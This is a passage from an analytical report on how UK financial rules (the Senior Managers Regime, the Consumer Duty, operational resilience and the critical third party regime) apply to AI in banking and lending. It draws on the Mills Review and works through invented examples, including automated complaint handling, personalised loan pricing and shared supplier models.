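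At first the system only drafts replies, and staff check and send them. The manager would need to show that the bank tested the system on past complaints before launch, and that staff have the time and information to disagree with its drafts. Mills warns that saying a person is "in the loop" will not be enough. The firm has to be clear about what that person should do, when they can intervene, and how it records their challenges. Suppose staff rewrote one draft in six in January and only one in sixty by June. The drafts may have improved, or staff may have stopped reading them. The manager could find out by slipping in drafts with deliberate mistakes and counting how many get through.

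The bank then lets the system settle claims of up to £200 by itself. This is level 5, because nobody approves the individual decisions. The manager now has to justify the limit and the types of case she excluded. Mills expects firms to fully automate routine, reversible work, but to keep human approval or review for cases such as complex complaints and possible fraud. The manager would also need a log that staff can use to reconstruct a decision, regular checks on a sample of cases, and the authority and technical means to stop the system quickly.

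Her sample should include refusals. If the system overpays a customer by £150, the loss appears in the bank's accounts, but a customer who is wrongly refused may just give up. The bank's figures can then look excellent even though it has a serious problem.

The supplier updates the model. The new version is better at most tasks, but it interprets the bank's instructions on financial hardship more strictly and starts refusing claims that the old version would have paid. Nobody at the bank has changed anything. The manager would want to show that the contract required the supplier to give notice, and that the bank either ran its test complaints through the new version before letting it settle anything or switched the system back to drafting until it had finished its checks. A message from the supplier that the update had performed well in its own tests would not help her much more than the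 letter from SABIS helped Abarca.

If the supplier refuses to give notice of updates, she can't make it do so after the event. The FCA could then reasonably ask why she let the system settle claims on those terms, since she had full control over that decision, whatever happened inside the model later.

Suppose the update leads to several hundred wrongful refusals. If an alarm showed the refusal rate jumping on the second day and she stopped the system on the third, the FCA would struggle to prove that she failed to take reasonable steps. If the rate doubled in six consecutive weekly reports and she never asked why, the FCA would have a fairly ordinary case against her. Either way, it would not need to explain the model's reasoning. The bank itself may have broken the rules in both cases, and may owe its customers compensation even if no individual was at fault.

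### When nobody had enough control

Mills accepts that greater AI autonomy, without guidance, could leave a gap in accountability. The regulator might not be able to tell who was responsible in practice, or the responsible person might have had no meaningful control over the outcome. He cites a 2021 philosophy paper by Santoni de Sio and Mecacci, *Four Responsibility Gaps with Artificial Intelligence*. The objection to the regime is that blame requires control, so a regime built on personal blame cannot apply to anyone if no one had enough control.

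The law firm Addleshaw Goddard gives the example of a senior manager who approves an AI tool that tested well, after receiving advice that it may sometimes behave unexpectedly for reasons no one can yet fix. She puts imperfect safeguards in place. The average wait for a decision falls from a month to two days, and 95% of customers get the same outcome they would have had without the tool. In the other 5% of cases, the tool fails badly and causes serious harm. Addleshaw Goddard sees strong arguments that she is not personally culpable, but thinks this is open to argument under the present regime.

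Her responsibility depends heavily on facts the example leaves out. If she could have predicted which customers would fall into the 5%, she could have kept them with human staff. If the failures came to light in the first month and she let the tool run for a year, its good average would be a poor defence. Such facts make her responsibility easier to explain, since she controlled whether to deploy the tool, where to set its limits and when to stop it. This weakens the objection, because a manager can control these decisions without controlling a particular output.

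A gap remains when she did all of that properly and customers still suffered. The regime deliberately holds no individual liable in such cases. The same was true of older technology, but AI may make these cases more common.

The FCA compares a manager with a competent one "in all the circumstances". If no bank can inspect a leading supplier's model, a manager who has not inspected it is no worse than her peers, and widespread ignorance could lower what counts as reasonable. The FCA could answer that a competent manager would not give important decisions to a system she can't check. HCR Law's *FCA's AI regulation of industry impacts* (2026) reports that some stakeholders already call it unduly burdensome to hold managers accountable for AI they do not fully understand, while the FCA maintains that it is reasonable to expect managers to understand it.

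One of Mills's replies to the worry about a gap is that accountability should stay with senior managers, who exercise it through systems, controls and oversight. He notes that an AI system can hardly be held accountable in law, because it has no legal personality and nobody can sue or prosecute it. This settles who should answer but does not show that the person will have enough information to answer well, which is the part of the problem Mills himself identifies at level 5.

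He also argues that personal liability could restrain reckless adoption. In a technological arms race, a firm might treat fines as a cost of growth, but an executive is less likely to treat a fine in their own name that way. This is plausible, though the TSB case suggests the deterrent is modest. Abarca paid about a tenth of one year's income, five years after the migration. The amount probably understates the effect, because a penalty also damages a career. But fear of liability can hold back careful firms too, and Addleshaw Goddard notes that the Treasury Committee appears to have received evidence of this. Mills has no measurement that separates the reckless projects the regime prevents from the useful ones it delays.

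His last reply is that technology may narrow the gap. Future models could be less opaque, for example by combining machine learning with explicit rules that show how the system reached an answer. Better checks before and after deployment could help managers detect problems, including in suppliers' models. But these are forecasts, and a manager who has to approve a system this year can't rely on tools that may exist in 2030. Mills also describes developments that could widen the gap, such as models that keep changing after deployment.

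### The reforms of 2025 and 2026

The Treasury, the FCA and the PRA were revising the regime while Mills was working on the review, so they had an opportunity to address AI. In July 2025 all three opened consultations on making the regime cheaper to run, with the shared aim of halving the burden on firms. The regulators published their first set of final rules on 22 April 2026.

None of the changes summarised in the FCA's *Senior Managers & Certification Regime Review* (2026) concerns AI. Criminal-record checks on candidates are now valid for six months instead of three. A firm with a sudden vacancy now has 12 weeks to apply for approval of a successor, whereas before it had to obtain approval within that time. Regulation Tomorrow's *FCA and PRA finalise rules on SMCR Phase 1 reforms* (2026) reports that the main points from respondents to the PRA were about the same 12-week rule. The law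 firm Simmons & Simmons, in *SMCR+ View* (2026), calls the changes "tweaks".

The Treasury plans larger changes that need legislation. It intends to let firms appoint some senior managers by notifying the regulators, without waiting for approval, and to move the detailed requirements for Statements of Responsibilities out of statute and into the regulators' rulebooks. Its list of reforms does not mention AI either, or any change to the duty of responsibility. The FCA said in April that it expected to consult on a second phase later in 2026 if the Treasury's changes went ahead.

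Some of the administrative changes could still affect an AI case. Firms now have up to six months to tell the FCA about changes to a Statement of Responsibilities. If a bank transfers responsibility for its complaints system from the head of operations to the head of technology in March, the FCA may not hear of it until September. The bank must still keep a full record, and investigators will depend on it to prove who was responsible on a particular date.

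The FCA also added guidance on the "other overall responsibility" function, which Abarca held at TSB. It expects the holder to be the most senior person reporting to the firm's governing body on their area. A head of AI who reports to the chief operating officer would probably not qualify, and the chief operating officer would still answer for the system.

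## What does the Consumer Duty require when AI deals with customers?

The Consumer Duty concerns what happens to customers, rather than the conduct of individual managers, which the Senior Managers Regime covers. A firm can breach the Duty even if no manager was at fault. The Duty applies when a bank's chatbot gives a saver the wrong answer and when a lender's model sets a borrower's interest rate.

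### How the Duty is built

The Duty starts with Principle 12, which requires a firm to "act to deliver good outcomes for retail customers". *PRIN 2A The Consumer Duty*, a chapter of the FCA's Handbook, sets out the binding detail. Three cross-cutting rules define what Principle 12 requires. A firm must act in good faith, avoid causing foreseeable harm, and enable and support customers to pursue their financial objectives.

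More detailed rules cover four outcomes:

- **Products and services.** The product must meet the needs of the customers the firm designed it for.
- **Price and value.** The price must be reasonable relative to the benefits.
- **Consumer understanding.** The firm must communicate so that customers can make properly informed decisions.
- **Consumer support.** Customers must be able to use the product, complain, switch or leave without unreasonable barriers.

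A firm that satisfies all four sets of outcome rules can still break a cross-cutting rule, because the cross-cutting rules are wider.

The Duty does not guarantee every customer a good outcome. The FCA judges a firm by what could reasonably be expected of a prudent firm that carries on the same activity with the same product and takes appropriate account of its customers' needs. A firm may still make a profit, and it does not have to protect customers from risks it reasonably believes they understood and accepted, such as a fall in the value of their shares.

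The Consumer Duty requires a firm to regularly monitor the outcomes its customers get, check whether any group does worse than another with the same product, and find the root causes of failures. At least once a year, the firm's board must review a report on the results and confirm whether it is satisfied that the firm complies. If the firm discovers that it has caused foreseeable harm, it must put this right, with compensation where appropriate, even if nobody has complained. A lender that cannot tell whether its AI model treats some groups of customers worse is therefore in breach of the monitoring rules, even if the model turns out to be fair.

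### Biased design

Before launching a product, a firm must define its target market, assess the risks to those customers and test the product. The design must not adversely affect groups within the target market, including vulnerable customers. If the tests show that the product does not meet the target market's needs, the firm must not launch it.

The Mills Review warns that AI may make fair design harder because models can embed historic patterns of bias. Suppose a lender trains a model on 20 years of its own loans, and for most of that time it rarely lent to self-employed people. The model has few examples of self-employed borrowers repaying, so it may treat irregular income as riskier than it is. This could disadvantage self-employed applicants even though nobody at the lender intended it. Removing the "self-employed" field from the data may not help if the model can infer self-employment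 from the pattern of payments into an account.

The FCA's *FG22/5 Final non-Handbook Guidance for firms on the Consumer Duty*, published in July 2022 before ChatGPT was released, gives examples of firms not acting in good faith. One is using algorithms, including AI, that embed or amplify bias and produce systematically worse outcomes for some groups, unless the firm can justify the difference objectively. A lender whose model produced worse outcomes for self-employed applicants, for example, would have to show that they default more often, or change the model.

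The lender's obligations are less clear when the model changes. Firms have to repeat the approval process for any "significant adaptation" of a product. A new fee clearly changes a loan, but a retrained model may refuse slightly more self-employed applicants without changing any of the loan's terms. A careful lender would decide in advance how large a shift in its refusals should lead it to repeat the process.

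### Personalised prices

Under the price and value rules, a firm must assess a product's value before launch and review it regularly. It must consider the total price, including contingent charges such as late fees, and whether vulnerable customers are less likely to get fair value. It may also compare the price with its costs, market rates and its other products. It cannot leave customers to judge the value. A firm that develops a product with a company the FCA does not regulate, which could include an AI supplier, remains fully responsible for meeting these rules.

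(Home, motor and other non-investment insurance has its own product and value rules elsewhere in the Handbook, although the rest of the Duty still applies to it.)

Lenders have long charged riskier borrowers more, and the FCA accepts that a high price may reflect the higher cost of serving them. But with enough data, a model can also predict how high a price a customer will accept. Mills is concerned that AI will make it harder to distinguish harmless personalisation from extraction, where customers pay more for no extra value.

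### Two borrowers with the same risk

In an invented example, Ruth and Daniel each ask the same lender for a five-year loan of £10,000. The lender's model gives them the same chance of default, and their loans cost the same to fund and administer. The model also predicts that Ruth will compare other lenders' rates and that Daniel will accept the first offer he gets. The lender offers Ruth an interest rate of 7% and Daniel 10%.

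For a loan *L* repaid over *n* months at a monthly interest rate *r*, the monthly payment is *Lr* / (1 − (1 + *r*)^−*n*). Dividing each annual rate by 12 to get *r* gives these figures:

| | Ruth | Daniel |
|---|---|---|
| Annual interest rate | 7% | 10% |
| Monthly payment | £198.01 | £212.47 |
| Total repaid | £11,881 | £12,748 |
| Interest paid | £1,881 | £2,748 |

Daniel pays £14.46 a month more than Ruth for an identical loan. Over five years, that adds up to about £868, or 46% more interest. If the lender has 20,000 customers like Daniel, it earns about £17 million from their reluctance to shop around.

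The model rated Ruth and Daniel as equally risky, so its ratings don't justify the gap of three percentage points between their interest rates. If the lender typically loses 60% of the outstanding balance when a borrower defaults, a gap that size would cover a difference of about five percentage points in the annual chance of default (5% × 60% = 3%).

The lender still has a reasonable defence. Under the FCA's guidance, charging different prices to different groups does not necessarily breach the Duty. The fair value test compares Daniel's price with the benefits he gets, not directly with Ruth's price. If other lenders would charge him between 9% and 11%, then 10% may be fair value and Ruth has simply got a good deal. The FCA also says, using insurance as its example, that a firm does not have to tell customers about cheaper options elsewhere.

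However, a firm assessing value may consider whether any product is priced significantly lower for a similar or better benefit, and Ruth's loan is such a product. The cross-cutting rules are also a problem for the lender. A firm must not take advantage of customers in a way that is likely to cause them detriment, and it must ensure that no part of its business unfairly exploits their behavioural biases. The FCA names inertia as one of these biases, and Daniel's rate is higher only because of inertia.

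The closest example in the guidance is price walking, in which insurers raise the price each time a customer renews. The FCA found that this could lead some groups to overpay significantly, and says this would not meet the Duty. Daniel's position is similar, but he is a new customer who can see the rate before he signs. The guidance allows discounts for new or existing customers if they are clear, transparent and offered up front. Ruth's discount was hidden from Daniel, who could not have known that a quick comparison might have earned him a lower rate.

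On these facts, the case against the lender looks stronger under the cross-cutting rules than under the fair value test. Much depends on what "unfairly" means, and the FCA would have an easier case if many of the customers paying 10% were vulnerable.

Suppose instead that the lender set the model only to maximise profit, without asking it to predict who would shop around, and the model found that people who apply by phone late at night tend to accept higher rates. Arguing that it didn't intend to exploit anyone would be a weak defence for the lender. The FCA does describe good faith as focusing on the intent behind a firm's actions, but its own example of biased algorithms does not depend on intent, and the rule on foreseeable harm covers omissions as well as acts. A prudent lender could predict that a model set only to maximise profit would find the customers who are easiest to overcharge.

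To defend its prices, the lender would need to split the three-point gap into risk, cost and everything else. It could check whether the model gave different rates to past applicants with the same default risk and costs. It would also need market rates for comparable loans and evidence on which customers pay more.

What the lender finds could depend on how it groups those customers. If it sorts them by credit score, Ruth and Daniel fall into the same group, and their average rate of 8.5% looks unremarkable. The gap between their rates appears only if the lender sorts customers by how likely they are to shop around. Firms must monitor whether "any group" gets different outcomes, but the rules don't list every group to check. The choice of groups matters more when a model can set a separate price for each person. The FCA applies the cross-cutting rules to pricing decisions at the level of the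 target market, and it is unclear how well that works when each customer faces a different price.

Compensation is uncertain too. If the FCA decided that the lender should have charged Daniel the same as Ruth, his loss would be £868. If it decided that anything up to 8.5% was fair, his loss would be about £438. Data protection and equality law might also apply to the lender's model, depending on the data it used and who paid more.

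### Whether customers understand

A firm must give customers the information they need in a form they are likely to understand. Where appropriate, it must test its communications before use and monitor their effect afterwards. In a one-to-one conversation it must also, where appropriate, tailor what it says to the customer and ask whether they have understood. The FCA applies this one-to-one requirement to branches, phone calls and "other interactive dialogue", which would presumably include a chatbot.

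AI could do some of this better than a leaflet can. A customer who is confused by an early withdrawal charge can ask for a simpler explanation, then for an example using her own balance. The Mills Review reports that in the Yonder survey, 75% of AI users trusted AI to explain things clearly, but only 23% trusted it to avoid misleading information. Users were right to separate the two, because a customer can find an explanation clear and still misunderstand what she has bought.

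Testing a chatbot is also harder than testing a leaflet. A bank can show the same leaflet to 200 people and ask them questions about it, but a chatbot may word its answer differently for every customer. The bank can try thousands of sample questions before launch. Afterwards it can review real conversations and ask some customers what would happen if they withdrew their money early. If a third of them get it wrong, too many customers misunderstand the terms, even if the transcripts look good.

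Mills is also concerned about personalised deceptive design. Websites already use defaults, prompts and awkward extra steps to steer people. An AI system could learn which of these works best on each customer and adapt them in real time. One saver who tries to close an account might see a warning about lost interest, while another has to click through three more screens. The Duty already prohibits firms from manipulating customers' emotions or biases in this way, or creating unreasonable barriers to leaving. But this would be hard to catch, because an FCA supervisor who opened the app would see only the version the system had chosen for her. The firm would therefore need to keep a record of what each customer saw.

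### One consent and thousands of decisions

Suppose a bank offers a level 5 service that moves spare money into savings within limits the customer sets. In January a customer tells it to keep £500 in her current account and save the rest. She understands this instruction and agrees to it. The system then checks her balance four times a day, making 1,460 decisions a year.

In June her employer cuts her hours and her pay becomes irregular. The day before her rent is due, the system moves £300 into an account with a notice period, and the rent payment fails. The system has stayed within the limits she set, but she set them when she was paid the same amount on the same day each month.

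People already give a single consent that covers many later transactions. A standing order can run for years, and a discretionary investment manager trades for clients without asking about each trade. The FCA lets firms that provide advisory or discretionary services rely on the objectives a customer has disclosed, unless they know, or could reasonably be expected to know, that the information is manifestly out of date. The savings service may or may not count as discretionary, but under similar reasoning the bank would struggle to argue that it could not have known her pay had changed, because its system was checking her account four times a day.

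The FCA judges whether harm was foreseeable partly by a firm's capabilities and the information it collects. A bank that uses AI to learn more about its customers may therefore have to prevent harm that a less well-informed bank could have missed.

A standing order is also predictable, because it pays the same amount to the same place. The savings system's decisions depend on its data and on a model that the bank may later update, so the customer knows much less about what she has agreed to. Mills says one-off consent may not be enough for continuous action, and that customers may be harmed before they realise it. He expects consent to become "more continuous and conditional".

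The bank could ask her to confirm the limits again when her income falls or when the bank makes a major change to the model. It could also stop transfers that would leave her unable to pay a regular bill, and give her an easy way to pause the service. Asking her to approve all 1,460 decisions would defeat the purpose of the service, and she would probably soon approve them without reading. The rules already require firms to give information at suitable points during a product's life and to build in "appropriate friction", meaning steps that give customers time to consider the risks. But they don't specify how often an AI service should stop to ask the customer. If she had chosen her own agent instead of using the bank's, its maker might not be subject to the Duty.

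### When a customer needs a person

Under the consumer support rules, a firm's support must meet customers' needs, including those of vulnerable customers. AI can help by answering simple questions when branches are closed. The Duty does not give customers a general right to speak to a human, but Mills thinks firms may still need people for complex or sensitive issues. He also wants firms to keep other routes open for customers who can't or don't want to use AI, for example because of disability, language barriers or low confidence.

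A man might contact his bank because his wife has died and he can't afford their joint mortgage alone. A chatbot can tell him which documents to send. But if it then repeats the standard payment options because it has no authority to offer anything else, the bank has not met his needs. The bank should have passed him to someone who could agree a new arrangement, and given that person a record of the conversation so he didn't have to repeat himself.

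Under the Consumer Duty, firms must give a person authorised to act for a customer, such as a daughter with power of attorney for her father, the same level of support as the customer. A firm whose chatbot recognises only the account holder would not be giving her that support. The FCA also considers a firm unlikely to comply if customers wait disproportionately longer to cancel a product than to buy one. A bank that uses AI to open accounts in two minutes but makes people queue for 40 minutes to close them would have trouble justifying the difference.

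As with wrongly refused complaints, the bank's figures may not show which customers gave up on the chatbot. The bank would need to ask a sample of customers who never reached staff whether they got what they needed.

### Where the Duty comes under strain

The Mills Review rates the Duty as effective up to level 3, though personalised recommendations at that level already raise questions about fair value and suitability for different groups. At level 4, it is also difficult to show that customers understood and consented. At level 5, continuous decisions may make it hard to provide evidence of outcomes.

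This fits the savings example well but the loan example less well. Daniel would pay the same extra £868 if a loan officer approved every offer by hand. His problem comes from what the model predicts about him and how the lender uses that prediction. A lender therefore can't assume that its prices comply with the Duty just because its AI operates at a low level of autonomy.

### Does the Duty act only after harm?

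A rule about outcomes may seem to let firms experiment on customers and deal with the harm later. Daniel, for example, would already have paid the extra interest by the time his lender had five years of repayment data.

In law, however, the Duty applies well before then. A firm must avoid causing foreseeable harm, and the FCA asks whether a prudent firm, acting reasonably, could have predicted the harmful result. Firms carry out the tests and value assessment before launch. Daniel's lender could have calculated the £868 difference before it made any loans, so the loss would be hard to describe as unexpected.

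The Duty gives customers less protection from harm that nobody could reasonably have predicted at the time, a particular concern with AI, because a firm is not responsible for failing to prevent it. Once the harm becomes apparent, a firm with a continuing relationship with the customer has to act, but the first customers affected may already have lost money.

The FCA can make more harms foreseeable by warning firms about them, because under the rules firms should respond to new sources of harm identified in its communications. Its list of good and poor practice publications on the Duty has ten titles, dated from February 2024 to January 2026. Their subjects include price and value, consumer support and the design of online journeys, but no title mentions AI. If the AI publication planned for later in 2026 described a lender that charged people more for not shopping around, other lenders could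 hardly claim that they had not foreseen the harm.

The objection is strongest on enforcement. The firm designs and runs its own tests before launch, and the Duty does not require the FCA to approve the results. If the lender never checks whether its model charges people like Daniel more, it has broken the rules from the first day, but the FCA may not find out until thousands of customers have overpaid.

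## Do the existing rules cover reliance on a few AI suppliers?

The Senior Managers Regime and the Consumer Duty deal with one firm at a time. A manager can press her supplier for evidence, and a lender can test its own prices, but neither can do much if 40 other firms use the same AI model and it fails for all of them at once. For this shared dependence, UK regulators rely on the operational resilience rules for firms, the PRA's expectations about how banks manage their models, and the critical third party regime for suppliers.

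### How much firms depend on suppliers

The Bank of England and the FCA survey firms about AI roughly every two years. Outside suppliers provided 39% of the AI systems firms reported in 2026, up from 17% in 2022 and 33% in 2024 (Wraight, 2026, *Third-party AI reaches 53% of high-materiality systems at UK financial firms*). Among the systems firms rated most important to their business, the share rose from 35% to 53% in two years.

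Three suppliers account for 79% of the cloud and computing relationships that firms reported in 2026, according to 凤凰网's *AI交易的3个顾虑摆在眼前，金融机构何时放权* (2026), a Chinese news site's summary of a Financial Times story on the survey. Two years earlier, the three largest suppliers made up 73% of the cloud providers that firms named and 44% of the model providers, according to the law firm Lewis Silkin's *FCA and Bank of England release insights on use of AI* (2024).

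Only about 100 firms completed the full 2026 survey, and they supplied the data themselves. Ten of them accounted for 43% of all the systems, so the percentages describe large, heavy users of AI better than a typical mortgage broker. High-importance systems made up only 7% of the total. But the trend towards outside suppliers has continued through three surveys, and while 40% of firms rate dependence on critical suppliers as a high or severe concern now, 63% expect it to be one in one to three years.

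### The resilience rules, step by step

The operational resilience rules cover banks, building societies, insurers, payment companies and some other large firms, but not most small advisers. They require a firm to take four steps, illustrated here with an invented bank that receives 10,000 customer contacts a day. The bank used to employ 200 people to answer them, but an assistant that runs on one outside AI model now handles 8,000, and 50 staff handle the rest.

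1. **Identify important business services.** These are services whose disruption could cause intolerable harm to consumers or threaten the integrity of the market. Sending out a copy of a statement probably doesn't qualify. Freezing a stolen card does, and about 600 customers a day ask for that.
2. **Set an impact tolerance.** This is the longest disruption the bank could allow before the harm becomes intolerable. It decides that no customer should have to wait more than two hours to freeze a card.
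3. **Map what the service depends on.** The bank lists the people, technology and suppliers involved. It discovers that its phone system uses the same AI model to work out why people are calling, so if the model failed, staff couldn't tell the 600 urgent calls from the other 9,400.
4. **Test severe but plausible scenarios.** The bank imagines losing the model for two days just after payday. Its 50 staff can answer 2,500 contacts a day, a quarter of the total. If they answer calls at random, about 450 of the 600 urgent callers don't get through on the first day.

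The bank has failed its own test and has to fix the problem. It adds a card-freezing button to its app and a keypad menu that works without AI, signs a contract with a second model supplier, and arranges for a contact-centre company to send 150 temporary staff in an emergency. It then reruns the test and passes.

This is a good result, and it didn't require a rule about AI. The existing rules suit outages well because they apply whatever the reason a service stops. They work less well when an AI model keeps running but gets worse. Suppose an update causes the assistant to tell one in 20 of the 600 customers that it has frozen a card when it hasn't. Each day, 30 people would have a thief still spending their money, while the bank's dashboard showed no downtime. Firms may also use measures of disruption other than time, and a careful bank would count failed freezes, but it would have to think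 of this beforehand.

### Checking a model that keeps changing

Banks also have to check the models themselves. Model risk management means keeping a list of the models a firm uses, testing each one before use (validation) and monitoring its results afterwards. The PRA sets out five principles for this in SS1/23, covering governance, identifying models and ranking them by risk, development and use, independent validation, and limiting the damage when a model performs badly.

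The statement applies to banks, building societies and large investment firms that have the PRA's permission to calculate their capital requirements with their own models. It does not cover insurers, banks without that permission or the thousands of firms that only the FCA supervises. Mills notes that some of these firms have their own governance frameworks.

Validation works well for a conventional credit model. A validator can run 50,000 old loans through it and compare the defaults it predicted with the ones that happened. The model does one task, and it stays the same until the bank changes it. A general-purpose language model must handle anything a customer types, and often there is no single correct answer to compare with. As in the complaints example, the supplier may also update it, so a pass in March is weak evidence about the version in use in September.

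In SS1/23, the PRA already expects banks to monitor models regularly and revalidate them periodically, not just test them once, and to hold models they buy to the same standard as models they build. The difficulty is mostly practical. Only 24% of respondents to the 2026 survey reported deep knowledge of their suppliers' AI systems, compared with 77% for systems they had built, and 81% relied on suppliers' assurances and contracts. The most common governance problem, selected by 54%, was applying model risk principles to suppliers' models. Some AI companies let customers stay on a fixed version for a while, which gives a bank time to retest, but they eventually retire that version.

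According to RegAlert's *The Bank and PRA Response to HMT, DSIT and DBT on AI* (2026), the Bank of England and the PRA will build on the existing principles, which do not single out any technology, and discuss them with firms at roundtables. They did not propose separate principles for AI when they wrote to ministers in April 2026. The law firm A&O Shearman's *BoE and PRA Response On AI In Financial Services* (2026) adds that AI is a supervisory priority for the year, so banks can expect more questions about their models even though the text of the principles has not changed. Mills advises the FCA to work with the PRA on better methods, including for the conduct risks of models and for firms that the PRA does not regulate.

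### Why every firm can comply and the system still be exposed

The bank in the example passed its test partly because it could call on 150 temporary staff. Suppose 11 other banks use the same AI model and have the same arrangement with the same contact-centre company. Each plan is sensible on its own, since each bank tested for a problem that affected only itself. But if the model fails, the 12 banks will ask for 1,800 people in total, and the company has only 400 to send. Their backup model may not work either, if its supplier can't take on all the largest supplier's customers within an hour.

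A second supplier may not be independent of the first. If a bank switches models, the new one may run in the same data centres as the old one. Mills maps the chain behind a financial AI service, from chips through data centres and cloud computing to models. He describes competition between model developers as fast-moving but the supply of chips as highly concentrated. Google appears at all three layers.

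This is why Mills finds that the resilience rules face difficulty from level 1 of the autonomy spectrum. A firm can depend on an AI system that makes no decisions. If 300 underwriters use an AI tool to read medical reports, the insurer has a serious problem when the tool becomes unavailable, even though a person made every decision. At level 1, though, Mills says the rules face only "increasing complexity" and thinks a firm's own controls still work. He expects those controls to become insufficient at levels 3 and 4, and at level 5 he thinks failures could spread between firms faster than the authorities can respond. The spectrum is a rough guide to this risk, because the effect of an outage depends on how many firms use a system and how quickly they could manage without it.

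Shared models can also do harm while they work normally, as with the four lenders that all turned down the fruit picker. Suppose each lender wrongly refuses one in ten creditworthy applicants. If their mistakes are independent, the chance that all four refuse the same person is 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1, or one in 10,000. If all four use the same model in the same way, the chance is one in ten. Among 50,000 creditworthy people, all four lenders would refuse about 5 in the first case and about 5,000 in the second. Each lender's error rate is the same in both cases, so a supervisor who checks the lenders separately would not see the difference.

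Real lenders fall between these extremes. They have never been fully independent, because they buy data from the same few credit reference agencies, but two lenders with the same model can still set different cut-offs. In the 2026 survey, 80% of firms had deployed AI agents but only 2% gave them a high degree of autonomy, which limits how far automatic decisions can move together today. The risk remains because staff who usually accept a shared model's recommendations will produce much the same pattern.

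Customers' own AI agents could also behave alike. Some people who spoke to the review worried that agents could move savings between banks instantly, making banks' funding less stable. Mills treats this as a theoretical possibility, but he says building societies and credit unions in particular might have to adapt because they rely heavily on deposits.

Regulators have limited information about which firms depend on which AI suppliers. The FCA can ask each firm for its map of suppliers, but a bank that buys a chatbot from a small software company may not record which model the chatbot uses. From 2027, firms must give regulators more detailed information about their suppliers, according to the law firm Linklaters' *UK designates four tech firms as critical to financial system*. How much that helps with AI will depend on whether the reports identify the model as well as the software company.

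### Direct oversight of suppliers

The critical third party regime began with a conclusion by the Bank's Financial Policy Committee, according to HM Treasury's (2024) paper on how it designates suppliers. Parliament then created the regime in the Financial Services and Markets Act 2023.

The Treasury decides which suppliers to designate, generally on the regulators' recommendation and after consulting the supplier. According to Compare the Cloud's *The Bank of England Now Oversees Your Cloud Provider*, it can designate a supplier only if it believes that failure or disruption of the supplier's services to financial firms could threaten the stability of the UK financial system or confidence in it. The Treasury designates a supplier by naming it in a statutory instrument.

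A designated supplier must follow six fundamental rules, which *Cloud provider designations 'bring UK critical third parties regime to life'*, by the law firm Pinsent Masons, compares to the high-level principles for regulated firms. It must also test its services against severe scenarios, report serious incidents and assess its own compliance. The Bank, the PRA and the FCA jointly oversee designated suppliers. They can demand information, investigate, and make and enforce rules, but only for the services that matter to the financial system. The FCA's *UK financial regulators to begin overseeing Critical Third Parties announced by Treasury* stresses that designation is not authorisation. Firms and the senior managers in charge of supplier relationships remain responsible for managing those suppliers.

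The regulators' rules took effect on 1 January 2025 but applied to nobody for the first 18 months. A large cloud outage affected many financial firms in October 2025, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *UK Announces List of First Critical Third Parties*. In January 2026 the House of Commons Treasury Committee told the Treasury to designate the major AI and cloud providers by the end of the year.

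The Treasury has now done the cloud part of this by designating four companies as critical third parties, with effect from 13 July. They are the companies through which Microsoft, Google, Amazon and Oracle provide cloud services in the UK (*UK financial system strengthened with new safeguards for major technology providers*, 2026). Five more designations followed on 17 November, bringing the total to nine. The five are BlackRock, Bloomberg and three suppliers of payment and other financial technology, Bottomline, Broadridge and Form3 (Wraight, 2026, *Treasury designates BlackRock, Bloomberg and three more firms as critical third parties*).

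Neither OpenAI nor Anthropic is on the list. Firms can buy their models through the large cloud providers, so some financial use of AI may already pass through a supplier the regulators oversee. But the regulators oversee only specified services, and ensuring that a data centre stays open is different from checking how a model behaves after an update. The Treasury Committee welcomed the July designations but said the government might need to consider naming specific AI firms, according to Lewis Silkin's *UK designates first technology providers under the critical third parties regime* (2026).

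The omission may be correct under the present test. If a chatbot developer went offline for a day in 2026, many bank employees would work more slowly and some customers would wait longer on the phone, but few people would doubt that their deposits were safe. This could change quickly as firms use AI in more important systems, and designation takes time. Mills points out that the regime can cover AI companies without a change to the law, because the test doesn't depend on what technology a supplier sells.

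The test fits outages better than shared mistakes. If four lenders use a model that misjudges the same customers, the supplier has still delivered the service it sold without interruption. The Treasury might argue that a serious flaw counts as a failure in the service, but it would still have to show a threat to the whole financial system. If several thousand people couldn't get a loan, that would be a real harm but probably wouldn't meet that standard.

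### What Mills proposed instead of new rules

Mills's second recommendation is closer coordination, mostly through existing bodies such as the AI Consortium, which the Bank and the FCA run with industry. He suggests that the FCA and the PRA consider a more formal way to look at AI risks across the sector, and that the FCA build a relationship with the AI Security Institute, the government body that tests advanced models. Because most of the large suppliers are American, he also wants more work through international groups. UK regulators had already started on this in January 2026, when they signed a memorandum with their European counterparts on overseeing critical technology companies, according to Insurance Journal's *UK Regulators Agree Deal to Coordinate With EU on Critical Third-Party Tech* (2026). The EU had designated 19 such companies two months earlier.

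He also recommends that the authorities consider a joint response plan for AI incidents. They already have a framework for disruptions across the sector, but he wants them to set out and rehearse when to escalate an AI problem, who does what and how the authorities communicate. Such a plan would help in the case of the cards that didn't freeze. One bank might report it to the FCA as a complaints problem and another to the PRA as a technical fault, while a third might not have noticed it. With a plan, somebody would have the job of connecting the reports and warning the other banks. But if the model's developer isn't a critical third party, the authorities would have to rely largely on its goodwill, or on its customers' contracts, to find out what had changed.

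This partly explains why Mills wants the FCA to consider asking the government for broader powers over critical third parties, alongside other new powers over companies outside its reach. He notes that the regime currently covers only systemic issues. The proposal is hard to judge because he does not specify the lower threshold or the powers. A power to require an AI company to explain an update that harmed customers at several banks would fill a clear gap, but it would take legislation, and the oversight would cost money. Financial News' *Regulators seek views on how to recover cost of overseeing cloud providers* (2026) reports that the three regulators are consulting until 19 January 2027 on how to recover the cost of overseeing the suppliers they already have.

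His sixth recommendation, AI-assisted supervision, is the most promising response to shared mistakes. Mills wants the FCA to use AI to compare complaints, prices and other outcomes across firms in near real time. He would cap the FCA's own systems at level 4.

Combining lenders' figures would make the effect of an update to a shared model easier to detect. Suppose lenders normally refuse 20% of applicants over 70, and an update raises the figure to 22%. For a lender with *n* such applications a month, the refusal rate has a standard error of √(0.2 × 0.8 / *n*). With 1,000 applications, that is about 1.3 percentage points, so a two-point rise could easily be due to chance, and the lender would have little reason to investigate. If the FCA combined the figures from 30 such lenders, the standard error would fall to 0.23 points. The same rise would then be almost nine times the standard error,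 which chance would be very unlikely to produce.

To do this, the FCA would need to know which lenders used the model, and every lender would have to record refusals and ages in the same way and send the figures promptly. Mills accepts that firms would have to provide better-structured data and that smaller ones would need longer to do it. He calls for a separate study of whether machine-readable data is necessary, so the system is probably some years away. The system would also detect harm only after the harm had started.

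### Whether the remedies match the risk

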